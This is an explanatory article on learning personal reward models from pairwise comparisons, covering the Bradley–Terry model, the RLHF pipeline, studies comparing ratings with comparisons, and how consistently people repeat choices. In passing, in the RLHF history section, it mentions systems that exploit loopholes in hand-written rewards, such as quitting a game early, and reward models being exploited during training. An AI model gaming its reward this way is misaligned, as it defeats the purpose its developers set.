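# Learning personal reward functions from pairwise comparisons

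## Background: from a choice between two answers to a reward

A personal reward function scores an AI system's answers according to one person's taste. The usual way to learn one is to show the person two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and repeat with other questions.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, gives two answers to the question "How can I improve my sleep quality?" The brief one is a single sentence recommending a regular bedtime, no late caffeine and a dark, quiet room. The detailed one contains much of the same advice, but has a title, a list of things to do tonight, a list of daily habits with reasons, and a suggestion to see a clinician if the trouble persists. Suppose Ruth, reading on her phone at midnight, picks the brief answer, while Omar, who has slept badly for months and wants a plan,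 picks the detailed one. Neither has made a mistake, and no single answer will suit both.

A *prompt* is the question a user types, and a *response* is an answer to it. A *pairwise comparison* is a person's choice between two responses to the same prompt, so Ruth and Omar have each supplied one. A *reward function* is a rule that gives each prompt and response a number, which is higher for responses the person likes more. Nobody can observe Ruth's reward function directly, so researchers train a *reward model* to estimate it from her choices. This is usually a language model with its final layer changed so that it takes in a prompt and a response and outputs one number instead of text.

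### The Bradley–Terry model

People are not perfectly consistent. Ruth might well pick the detailed answer on a quiet Sunday. Something has to connect fixed rewards to wavering choices, and in most of this work it is the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

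Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two responses, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, the probability of choosing A is 0.50. It rises to 0.73 if A's reward is higher by 1 and to 0.95 if it is higher by 3. If A's reward is lower by 1, the probability is 0.27, or 1 − 0.73.

The gap is also the logarithm of the odds, so each extra point of reward multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7, and a gap of 3 means odds of roughly 20 to 1. An older form of the model gives each item a positive "strength" p, and A's chance of beating B is A's share of their combined strength, p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Substituting p = e^r gives the formula above.

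The predicted choice between two responses depends only on the difference between their scores. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) give an example in *PerSPL*, a method for training personal reward models. A model scores the two responses to one prompt at 101 and 100, and the two responses to another prompt at 1 and 0. The gap is 1 in both cases, so the predicted choices are identical, even though the losing response to the first prompt scores 99 points higher than the winning response to the second. Adding any constant to both scores for a prompt does not change the predictions. Comparisons within a prompt therefore cannot show that Ruth was happier with the sleep answer than with a recipe she asked for the day before. They also cannot show that she was happy with either sleep answer. As Lambert points out, the chosen response only has to be better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

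Under the formula, a large gap means that the person's choice is predictable, but they may not care much about it. Someone with a mild but consistent preference for short answers will produce a larger gap than someone who feels strongly but keeps changing their mind.

The model also assumes that a person's preferences form a single order. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, use rock, paper, scissors to show how this can fail. Each option beats one rival and loses to the other, so no set of three scores can reproduce the pattern. A person who prefers A to B for its brevity, B to C for its warmth and C to A for its accuracy would show the same pattern. The Bradley–Terry model is a useful approximation to how people choose, but its errors carry over to the methods built on it.

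### From Thurstone to language models

In 1927, Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* proposed a way to place handwriting specimens, children's drawings or shades of gray on a numerical scale by asking an observer which of two had more of some quality. An observer shown the same pair on different occasions gives different answers, and Thurstone used this inconsistency to estimate how far apart the two are. If one specimen beats another 95 times in 100, they are far apart on the observer's scale, and if it wins 55 times in 100, they are close. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, as it is for Bradley–Terry rewards, so any specimen can serve as the origin.

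Thurstone's law originally described a single observer who judges every pair many times. To apply it to a group in which each judge sees each pair once, Thurstone had to add an assumption about how impressions vary from person to person. The assumption seemed safe for practical purposes, unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". Ruth and Omar are split in this way, and much of the work on personal rewards amounts to dropping the assumption.

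The mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced the formula with the logistic curve in 1929 to estimate the playing strengths of competitors in a tournament, and the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized it in 1952. It differs from the simplest version of Thurstone's law mainly in using the logistic curve instead of the normal distribution. The classical model assigns one score to each item, so an item that nobody has compared has no score. A reward model replaces these individual scores with a function that computes a score from the text. Fang and colleagues emphasize that this function can predict preferences between responses that nobody has judged.

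The need for such a function came from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Someone has to specify the reward, and hand-written rewards have often worked poorly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes cases in which a system found loopholes, such as quitting a game early to avoid losing points. In 2011 two groups independently proposed inferring the objective from people's preferences between behaviors instead. Christiano, Leike and colleagues then made the idea work with large neural networks, as reported in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and fitted a reward model to the choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. About 900 comparisons,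 made in under an hour, were enough to teach a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, a task for which it is hard to write a reward by hand.

Researchers applied this approach to language models from 2019 onward. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern with InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its earlier model GPT-3. Later that year, OpenAI used the same methods for ChatGPT, with slight changes in data collection.

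### How the pipeline uses a reward

The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and its classic form has three stages. First, contractors write good responses to a set of prompts, and engineers train the language model to imitate them. Contractors then rank several of the model's own responses to each prompt, and the engineers fit a reward model to the pairs in these rankings. For this second stage, Ouyang and colleagues used about 40 contractors and 33,000 prompts, with four to nine responses per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. In the last stage, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for moving too far from the model's starting point makes it less likely to exploit the reward model's mistakes.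 The contractors preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model, which was trained this way, to those of the equally large GPT-3 85% of the time.

The reward model replaces the contractors during that last stage, when the algorithm needs far more scores than people could supply. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of their system's interactions with its environment. RLHF is now one of a longer series of training steps, which includes reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Some methods train the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Pairwise preference is still the default way to operate RLHF, according to Lambert.

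Comparisons suited this pipeline for practical reasons. A contractor can often recognize a good answer that they could not have written. Comparisons also don't require a shared scale, whereas if Ruth's "4 out of 5" is Omar's "3", somebody has to reconcile their ratings before using them together. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores, though later evidence complicates this finding.

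The Bradley–Terry model is also mathematically convenient because it is a form of logistic regression, a familiar statistical tool. To fit it, engineers adjust the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. They can train any neural network that outputs a single number this way, using standard software. The arbitrary zero point does no harm, because engineers can shift the rewards to a convenient average for the reinforcement learning stage.

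### One reward for everybody, or one for each person

The procedure so far doesn't record who made which choice. It produces a *pooled reward model*, one reward model fitted to everybody's comparisons as if they came from one person. If half of all users choose like Ruth and half like Omar, the best-fitting reward gap between the two sleep answers is 0, and the model has no basis for giving either group the answer it prefers. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) makes the same point with one user who likes formal responses and another who likes casual ones. The shared reward averages their conflicting signals and satisfies neither user.

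An uneven split is arguably worse because it is harder to notice. Suppose 73% of users always choose the brief answer and 27% always choose the detailed one. The pooled model learns a reward gap of 1, the same gap it would learn if every user chose the brief answer 73% of the time. Giving everyone brief answers is reasonable in the second case, but in the first it gives 27% of users the answer they didn't want every time.

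There is still evidence for pooling. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four of the groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of people in the left-out group 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for people in the groups they had trained on. A pooled reward can therefore predict the choices of new people, at least when they have passed the same screening test and work from the same instructions. The contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, but one cannot tell from that figure alone how much of the disagreement came from carelessness and how much from differences in taste. The paper acknowledges that its procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly its labelers and researchers, and not to human values in general.

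A *personal reward model* is one whose scores depend on whose preferences it is predicting. In the notation of Xu and colleagues, the reward r(x, y) of response y to prompt x becomes r(x, y, u), where u stands for the user, and the Bradley–Terry formula applies to each person separately:

P(user u prefers A to B) = σ(r(x, A, u) − r(x, B, u))

If A is the brief answer, Ruth's gap might now be 1 and Omar's −1, so the model predicts that Ruth will choose the brief answer with probability 0.73 and Omar with probability 0.27. The later stages can stay mostly the same. Engineers can train a language model to increase the personal reward, or they can leave the language model unchanged, have it write several responses, and give the user the one with the highest personal reward.

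The extra letter in the formula means that more data is needed from each person. A pooled model can learn from everyone's comparisons, but what is distinctive about Ruth has to be learned from Ruth's own choices. In the experiments of *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), fitting a separate reward model to each person worked poorly because the models could not draw on what users have in common. Many current methods fall between these two approaches. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) describes one common design, in which all users share a small set of *base reward functions* and differ only in their *user weights*, the numbers that set how much each base reward function counts for one person.

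Even a handful of weights must be learned from the user's comparisons, and each comparison provides little information. Ruth's choice at midnight took her a few seconds and showed only that she preferred the brief answer to the detailed one, for that prompt and on that occasion. It did not record how strongly she preferred it, or whether she was reacting to the length, the layout or the mention of a clinician. More comparisons would help to settle that, but each one requires reading two more responses, and few users will do many. When Xu and colleagues tested their method on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare the answers of rival chatbots, they had 25 labeled comparisons for each user in the training data and 12 for each new user.

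## Choosing between comparisons, ratings and other questions

Ruth had to read two answers about sleep to make one choice, which had only two possible outcomes. A designer could instead have asked her to rate an answer out of five, give it a thumbs up or down, or write what to change. These options differ in how much work they give Ruth and in what an engineer can learn from her reply.

| Question | What Ruth does | What her reply reveals | How it can mislead |
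|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Reads two answers and picks one | Which she prefers for this prompt | A coin flip, or a choice between two bad answers, looks like a real preference |
| Comparison with a tie or a strength | Picks one and adds "slightly" or "much", or marks them equal | Also how large the difference seems to her | People mean different things by "much", and a tie is an easy way out of a hard choice |
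| Numerical rating | Reads one answer and gives it, say, 4 out of 5 | A rough level, including whether the answer was any good | Omar's 4 may be Ruth's 3, and answers with equal scores have no order |
| Thumb up or down | Reads one answer and clicks | Whether it was acceptable | Two approved answers have no order, and the lack of a click could mean anything |
| Ranking | Reads several answers and orders them | Every comparison among them | One careless placement spoils several comparisons, and a single order hides any inconsistency |
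| Rubric | Checks one answer against a list of criteria | Which criteria it meets | Nothing outside the list can count, and the list's author sets the weights |
| Correction or comment | Edits an answer or explains what is wrong with it | What to change, and sometimes why | It takes effort, and her explanation may not be the real reason |

An engineer can often convert ratings into comparisons. If Ruth rates the brief answer 5 and the detailed one 3, the engineer can infer that she would have picked the brief one. This fails when she rates both answers 4, and such ties are bound to be common on a short scale. Comparisons cannot be converted into ratings, because they show only which answer she likes more.

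People normally get one answer from a chatbot, so asking about that answer interrupts them least. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), an overview of learning from feedback on translations and similar output, argues that developers cannot realistically expect ordinary users to give feedback on more than one output. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) describes thumbs ratings as potentially cheaper and easier than comparisons, and adds that the value of a comparison depends heavily on which items are compared. If a designer pairs the brief sleep answer with a garbled one, the designer learns nothing from Ruth's choice about her taste for brevity.

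Replies that are easy to give can also be useless for learning. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) describes an earlier attempt to improve an online shop's translation system with 148,000 star ratings that users had given to about 70,000 product titles. Learning from the ratings failed, and the suspected reason was that they were unreliable.

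Replies in words take a lot of time. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a project on simulating individual people's judgments, 21 evaluators each judged 100 items from each of two datasets. Picking a category took just under a minute on average, and explaining the decision aloud afterwards took about five minutes more. Highlighting adds much less time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators who chose between two long responses and also marked the passages they liked and disliked spent 455 seconds per pair, against 419 seconds for the choice alone. Most of the work was reading, which the choice required anyway. Each marked-up pair yielded about ten training pairs instead of one, although the extra pairs were synthetic, built from the disliked passages rather than from further choices by the annotator. A user can also describe their taste once, in general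 terms, and a language model can be given that description with every prompt.

### Are comparisons easier?

Researchers often cite Thurstone for the claim that people find it easier to compare two things than to score one. Studies have tested this mainly by timing the judgments and measuring how much people agree. Overall, the results favor comparisons, but the margins vary widely, and several of the larger ones have other explanations.

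*Here or There* (Carterette, Bennett and colleagues, 2008) is one of the cleaner tests of ratings against comparisons. Six Microsoft employees experienced in judging web pages judged results for 51 search queries. For some queries they rated each page on a five-point scale from "Bad" to "Perfect". For others they chose the better of two pages, and for the rest they could also say that the better page was "definitely" better. The median time was 6.33 seconds for a rating and 2.87 seconds for a choice without the "definitely" option.

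Part of that gap arose because the preferred page stayed on the screen after each choice and a new page replaced the other one, so the assessors often had only one new page to read. Carterette and colleagues therefore looked separately at judgments in which a page appeared for the first time. Comparing was still faster, with a median of 3.89 seconds for a choice and 6.33 seconds for a label.

The assessors also agreed more often when they compared pages. If one preferred a page, another made the same choice about 76% of the time, whereas preferences inferred from the five-point labels matched about 66% of the time. The second figure depends on how one treats equal labels, and the researchers broke these ties with a simulated coin flip. If two assessors had agreed on more than 80% of the tied pairs when made to choose, the labels would have shown more agreement than the comparisons.

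#### Lawyers, rubrics and length

A much larger gap appears in *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of legal work. Fifty-one practicing lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, judged AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks. A language model wrote the answers to three intended standards, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate", following instructions that called for different levels of depth, precision and nuance. For each task, a lawyer saw one answer of each standard and either scored all three against a rubric written by legal experts or compared every pair. The lawyers supplied 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

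The researchers then checked how well each method recovered the intended order. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the comparisons for each task and averaged the rubric scores. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With only three standards, swapping two neighbors lowers it to 0.5. The correlation averaged 0.908 across tasks for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. The median comparison took 1.92 minutes, and the median rubric score took 4.73 minutes.

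These correlations describe the lawyers as a group. Each task had about 51 comparisons, or 17 for each pair of standards, and the Bradley–Terry fit averages out much of their noise. Individually, the lawyers picked the answer with the higher intended standard in 66.9% of comparisons and gave it the higher rubric score 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. If 17 people are each right with probability 0.669, independently of one another, their majority is right about 93% of the time. An engineer who wants to learn Ruth's taste can't average her answers with those of 16 other people, so the gap between 66.9% and 54.2% is more relevant than the correlations.

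Length complicates the result further. The answer intended to be better was also longer in 99.3% of the comparisons. In a follow-up, 12 of the lawyers rejudged 300 pairs in which the researchers replaced the weaker answer with a new version longer than the excellent one. The share of choices for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Yang and colleagues estimate, under a simple model in which being longer helps as much as being shorter hurts, that about 66% of the original advantage over chance is associated with length. They also point out that a longer legal answer may contain more useful analysis. Either way, some of the speed may come from lawyers using length as a shortcut.

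This study tested comparisons against detailed rubrics, not simple ratings. Checking a long answer against a list of criteria takes time, and a different list might have recovered the order better. The study is good evidence that those rubrics were a slow way to capture what the lawyers noticed. It doesn't show whether Ruth would find it easier to pick one of two answers about sleep or to rate one of them out of 5.

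#### Captions and paintings

Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, compared choices with ratings. Eight people answered ten questions in each of three tasks: rating how well a caption fitted its image from 1 to 5, choosing the better match of two image-caption pairs, and choosing the better of two captions for one image. Rating took 10.16 seconds on average, and the two kinds of choice took 9.45 and 9.52 seconds. The researchers acknowledge that this is not a significant advantage, and four of the eight people were slower at choosing between captions for one image than at rating. They point out that comparing required about twice as much reading, so the decision itself may have been quicker.

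People agreed with each other more when they compared items directly than when they rated them. The study measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two people agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The average κ was 0.85 for choices between different images, 0.78 for choices between captions of the same image, and 0.69 for preferences inferred from the ratings. But the comparisons used easier pairs. In the choices between different images, the two items differed by an average of 2.57 points on the five-point scale, according to the original dataset's ratings. The preferences inferred from ratings covered every pair of items that a person had scored differently, including close ones. Agreement was also lower in the same-image task, where the average difference was only 1.16 points.

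A related experiment with paintings comes closest to personal taste. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments*, Bethi, Jhade and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate ten paintings for beauty and for liking, and to choose between the paintings in ten pairs. Choosing took an average of 10.7 seconds per pair, and rating took 27.3 seconds per painting. But each painting needed two ratings, and the averages come from only five people, after the researchers dropped two who gave constant responses. Different people's answers were also about 30% less correlated for comparisons than for ratings, the opposite of the result for captions.

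#### Translations and Krippendorff's α

The study by Kreutzer and colleagues is usually cited as evidence for the other side, but its main number needs careful interpretation. They used two systems to translate sentences from TED talks from German into English, producing 400 pairs of translations. Sixteen students fluent in both languages rated the 800 translations one at a time on a five-point scale, and 14 others compared them in pairs, with a "no preference" option. A quarter of the material appeared twice, so the researchers could measure each person's consistency as well as agreement between people.

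They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which compares the disagreement in the data with the disagreement expected by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose two people disagree on 20% of pairs, and would disagree on 50% if someone shuffled their answers at random. Then α is 1 − 0.2/0.5, or 0.6. An α of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. For numerical ratings, the usual version of α squares the difference between two scores, so a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts 16 times as much as one between 1 and 2.

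| Krippendorff's α | Five-point ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Between people, all answers | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Between people, after adjusting each person's scores to a common average and spread | 0.28 | – |
| Between people, keeping only the most self-consistent | 0.51 (8 of 16 people) | 0.39 (5 of 14 people) |
| Between people, leaving out the most disputed translations | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| The same person on repeated items | 0.40 | 0.51 |

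Ratings were more reliable than comparisons (0.51 against 0.39) only after Kreutzer and colleagues adjusted the scores and dropped at least half of the people in each group. When they instead left out the most disputed translations, comparisons were slightly ahead. On the full data, they found the two methods about equally reliable. Participants were more consistent with themselves when comparing, but there were so few of them that the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.16). Participants also found comparing slightly easier, giving it 5.7 on a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy), against 4.8 for rating.

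Ratings did have an advantage when the researchers trained reward models. A model fitted to the adjusted ratings correlated more strongly with an independent measure of translation errors than a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the comparisons (about 0.22 against 0.13, both in the right direction). When the researchers used each reward model to train a translation system, the one based on ratings raised the system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, by 1.1 points, slightly more than the 0.8 from comparisons. These models were small and the data scarce, so the result may not carry over to today's reward models. It does suggest that a question can be easy for people to answer without being the one a model learns most from.

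### Agreement about quality is not ease of expressing taste

Most of these measures count disagreement between people as error. That makes sense for a mistranslation or a caption that describes the wrong picture, but not for the sleep answers, where Ruth prefers the brief one and Omar the detailed one. Even if a question captured both of their tastes perfectly, their answers would disagree whenever their tastes differed, and α could be 0 or below. The low agreement in the painting study may count against comparisons, or it may show that people like different paintings.

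Learning a personal reward also weakens the standard argument against ratings, which is that people use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of experts judging aesthetic quality, the share of scores at the ends of the five-point scale ranged from 10% to 81% across experts. Such differences are a serious problem for a reward model fitted to everyone's ratings together. A model fitted to Ruth alone only has to compare her scores with one another, so it doesn't matter what Omar means by a 4. Her own use of the scale can still drift from week to week.

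The problem returns when a method also uses data from other people, as most personal methods must. An engineer can correct for Ruth's habits by subtracting her average score, but needs a fair number of her ratings to estimate it. If she has given only three ratings, all of them 4, the engineer can't tell whether she is a generous rater who was unimpressed or a strict one who was delighted. Comparisons don't need this correction, even when there are only three of them. This is probably the best argument for using comparisons to learn personal reward functions, but none of the studies of agreement tests it.

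A direct test would give the same people equal time with both kinds of question and see which set of answers better predicts what they choose later. None of the studies above did this. Bethi and colleagues ran a partial version of this test using an older dataset in which five people had each rated 477 paintings. For each person, they trained one model on ratings of about 140 abstract paintings and another on comparisons derived from those ratings. Predictions of that person's beauty scores for new paintings correlated with the real scores at 0.40 for the ratings model and at 0.28 to 0.34 for the comparison models, depending on the number of comparisons. This setup could not show comparisons at their best, because the models were tested on predicting ratings and the comparisons inherited any errors in the original ratings. Bethi and colleagues concluded that predicting individual preferences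 was not feasible with this data, even with about 140 ratings per person.

### Comparison prompts in consumer products

ChatGPT has sometimes shown users two responses side by side with the question "Which response do you prefer? Your choice will help make ChatGPT better." In *Stupid Feature*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user complains that the two responses were practically the same, differing in the capitalization of the first word. At other times both were wrong, and the user felt forced to endorse one. Another participant disliked having to choose between conflicting answers and once hit the hourly message limit after reloading to avoid the choice. In *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, from the same forum, a user objects that the prompt turns customers into unpaid testers and reports deleting the chat whenever it appears.

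These are anecdotes from people annoyed enough to post, so they don't show how common the problems are. But they do match weaknesses in the method. For example, comparisons don't record whether either response was any good. The user who picks the response with the capital letter provides no useful information. If annoyed users also click at random to get rid of the prompt, an engineer can't tell their clicks from real preferences.

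Companies seem to use the votes mostly to improve models for all users rather than to adapt a model to the voter. Google's *Feedback* policy for AI Studio, its workspace for developers, describes occasional side-by-side comparisons as a way to learn which outputs users find most helpful. It says that feedback is voluntary and that Google uses it to improve its products and models, but doesn't mention adapting a model to the person who voted. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, says that conversations may be used for training unless the user opts out. It doesn't mention side-by-side votes or using them to adapt a model to the individual. If a user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation.

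The image generator Midjourney is an exception. According to Midjourney's *Personalization*, a help page for version 6 of its model, users who have ranked enough pairs of images can add a short code to a prompt to get pictures adapted to their own choices. They can also use someone else's code to get pictures adapted to that person's taste. Midjourney's *Profiles and Moodboards* says that a profile takes 40 ratings to start and about 200 to become fairly stable, and that it improves further by 2,000. Few people would compare 200 pairs of chatbot answers, because reading answers takes longer than looking at pictures.

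Midjourney has a great many pairwise votes and a product that depends on personal taste, but it has since introduced another way to ask users what they like. Its *Personalization and Web Updates* announces an interface in which users click through a scrolling list of images. The company expects this to be faster, more accurate and more fun, and recommends it partly because it spares users the anxiety of one-against-one comparisons. It gives no figures, so this is a developer's judgment and not a measured result.

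The pseudonymous writer gwern had already complained about the older system, having ranked 5,445 pairs in a week and felt that little improved after roughly the first 400. The complaint was mainly about the pairs. Someone who prefers a De Stijl painting to a photograph of a swimsuit model may be reacting to the medium, the colors or the subject, and the choice does not reveal which.

### Designing the question

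Comparisons should include a tie option for when people have no preference. Without one, Omar's choice between two near-identical answers is recorded as a preference, and a model needs many such random choices to infer that he doesn't care. A tie records his indifference directly, but people may also use ties to avoid effort. Among the experts in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the share of ties ranged from 0 to 25.7%, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the group. Carterette and colleagues left out a tie option because of this risk, although a follow-up study that let assessors mark duplicates gave similar results.

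A single "no preference" button, as in the translation study, doesn't show whether both responses were good or both were bad. Separate buttons for "both are fine" and "both are bad" would show this, and would restore some of the information about how good each response is that comparisons lack. In the search study, assessors could mark a page "Bad", after which it never came up again. Carterette and colleagues calculated that this option, combined with a sorting procedure that skips pairs whose result follows from earlier choices, would cut the number of judgments for 15 pages from 105 to about 40. A chatbot also needs a "skip" button for people in a hurry, who have no opinion to record.

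Strength scales are less clearly worth having. When one search assessor called a page "definitely" better, a second chose the same page most of the time but added "definitely" in only 13% to 25% of cases. People apparently mean different things by the word. One person might still use it consistently, so it is safer to compare Ruth's "definitely" with her own plain choices than with Omar's "definitely". A scale can also force people to pick a side when they see a tie. In *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, a 2023 guide for annotators, Lambert uses a slider from 1 to 8 with no midpoint and tells people who see a tie to pick 4 or 5. An engineer who keeps only the direction of these answers will record every tie as a preference.

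Asking for several judgments at once also has limits. In *The urban right to AI* (2026), 18 participants compared images on criteria such as accessibility, using sliders from −1 to +1, with 0 as neutral. Putting six criteria on one screen tired people and made the interface harder to use, while three worked better.

The longer the responses, the fewer comparisons a user will have the patience to make. At the speeds in these studies, ten minutes is enough for about 200 choices between web pages, five comparisons of legal answers, or one comparison of the long responses in the highlighting study. Short responses are therefore better for a first estimate of someone's preferences. But they can't show whether the person likes headings in a long plan or loses patience on the second page, so a product that writes long answers also needs some comparisons of long responses.

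The relative length of the two responses needs as much thought. The lawyers' choices changed sharply when the weaker answer became the longer one, so a designer who lets length vary freely may learn little about other preferences. A designer can better find out whether Ruth likes a suggestion to see a clinician by showing her two answers of similar length, one with the suggestion and one without. A test of whether she likes brevity should vary the length and keep the advice the same.

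Finally, the software should randomize which response appears first and record the order. If Omar tends to click on the left and the brief answer is always there, he will appear to prefer brevity. Randomizing the position turns his habit into noise, which weakens the evidence without favoring either answer. With only a dozen comparisons, though, coin flips could still put the brief answer on the left nine times, so it is better to place it on each side six times, in random order. Recording the order also lets an engineer add a constant for the left-hand side to the Bradley–Terry formula and estimate Omar's habit separately from his taste.

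## Measuring how consistently one person answers

Omar might answer differently if he saw the same two responses again, because of his mood, his attention, a habit of clicking on the left, or how close the two responses are. To measure the combined effect, a researcher shows him comparisons he has already made. The share on which he makes the same choice is his *test–retest agreement*.

Agreement between people is different from one person's consistency. Suppose Ruth and Omar judge the same ten pairs, choose opposite responses every time, and repeat all their choices a week later. They agree with each other on 0% of pairs and with themselves on 100%. A pooled reward model can predict only half of their choices, whereas a personal one could predict them all. Now suppose instead that each of them chooses the brief answer at random 75% of the time. On average, they agree with each other on 62.5%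 of pairs (0.75² + 0.25²), and each agrees with their own earlier choices at the same rate. All their disagreement comes from inconsistency, so a personal reward model would predict their choices no better than a pooled one.

How often people repeat their own choices is therefore most useful to know alongside how often they agree with one another. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If they would also have repeated about 73% of their own choices, they had little personal taste for a model to learn, whereas a repeat rate of 95% would mean they had a lot.

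### What happens when people answer again

The most relevant evidence comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), in which people compared two answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. The same model wrote both answers, but it had access to details about the person's life for only one. Participants rated each pair on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

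They preferred the same answer again in 51 of the 75 cases (68.0%), compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. They did so in 73.9% of cases (34 of 46) when they had first called one answer much better, and in 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had first called it slightly better. Near-identical answers probably don't explain the changes in preference, because the researchers had selected pairs that differed substantially.

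This is a very small sample. Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the overall figure would run from about 57% to 77%, and it should be wider because the comparisons came from only ten people. The gap between strong and slight preferences is plausible, but a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in six. Some of the 24 changes may also have been moves to "about the same" rather than reversals, but the paper doesn't say how many.

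*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, November 2026) found much steadier answers to a different question. Eight people rated how similar two chatbot responses were, from 1 to 5. Each person rated three pairs a second time, at least 12 items later and with the responses in reverse order. Across the 24 repeats, the rating for overall similarity was identical in 16, the rating for form in 18 and the rating for meaning in 19. No rating changed by more than one point.

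These figures aren't directly comparable with 68%, because people were judging a property of the texts rather than saying which one they wanted, and the repeats came within the same session. Ratings of meaning had the most exact repeats but the lowest agreement between people, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.33 against 0.61 for form. With only 24 repeats, the ranking by exact repeats could easily be due to chance, but people can evidently hold steady views about meaning that others don't share.

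Explicit criteria probably make a person's answers more consistent. In *Soft Measures for Extracting Causal Collective Intelligence* (2024), raters compared two sets of cause-and-effect statements extracted from a text, following written rules such as preferring names close to the original wording. Their self-consistency was 90.5%. Even an expert can be consistent on one question and inconsistent on another about the same text. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's function, then do it again months later. The expert placed the boundaries in much the same places but often chose different labels.

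Some researchers check consistency without repeating any comparisons. In *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026), five evaluators compared texts written to rebut harmful claims. The researchers ranked the texts by each evaluator's wins minus losses and found that 83–89% of that evaluator's choices fitted the ranking. This is higher than 68% partly because each choice also helped to determine the ranking. An evaluator made 170 choices among 130 texts for each claim, so a typical text appeared in only two or three comparisons. By a rough calculation, about 80% of random choices would fit a ranking made this way. The researchers compared their results with a baseline from shuffled data, which is a sensible precaution for anyone using this check.

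### The most accurate prediction possible

If Omar sometimes answers the same comparison differently, no model can reliably predict all of his answers. His test–retest agreement therefore sets an upper limit on held-out accuracy, the share of correct predictions on comparisons not used to fit the model. The derivation of this limit assumes that his two answers to a repeated comparison are independent, like two flips of the same weighted coin.

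Take one comparison, and let m be the probability of the response he is more likely to choose. The best possible model always predicts that response and is right with probability m. His two answers agree if he picks his usual response both times or the other response both times, which has probability m² + (1 − m)². The algebra is easier with m = (1 + d)/2, where d is 0 if he is flipping a fair coin and 1 if his choice is certain. For that comparison,

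best accuracy = (1 + d)/2

agreement = (1 + d²)/2

Over many comparisons, the average agreement a is (1 + the average of d²)/2, so the average of d² is 2a − 1. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so the average of d is at most √(2a − 1). This gives the ceiling:

best accuracy ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1))/2

For an agreement of 68%, 2a − 1 is 0.36, its square root is 0.6, and the ceiling is (1 + 0.6)/2, or 80%. Conversely, if Omar picks his usual response 80% of the time on every pair, he gives the same answer twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

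A model can reach the ceiling only if all pairs are equally hard to predict. Suppose the person is certain about 36% of pairs and chooses at random on the other 64%. He still repeats 68% of his choices, but the best model is right only 68% of the time. This is the worst case, because d² is never larger than d. The best possible accuracy therefore lies between the test–retest agreement and the ceiling.

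| Test–retest agreement | Best possible accuracy is at least | and at most |
|---|---|---|
| 58.6% (slight preferences, memory study) | 58.6% | 70.8% |
| 68.0% (all preferences, memory study) | 68.0% | 80.0% |
| 73.9% (strong preferences, memory study) | 73.9% | 84.6% |
| 90.5% (choices with written criteria) | 90.5% | 95.0% |

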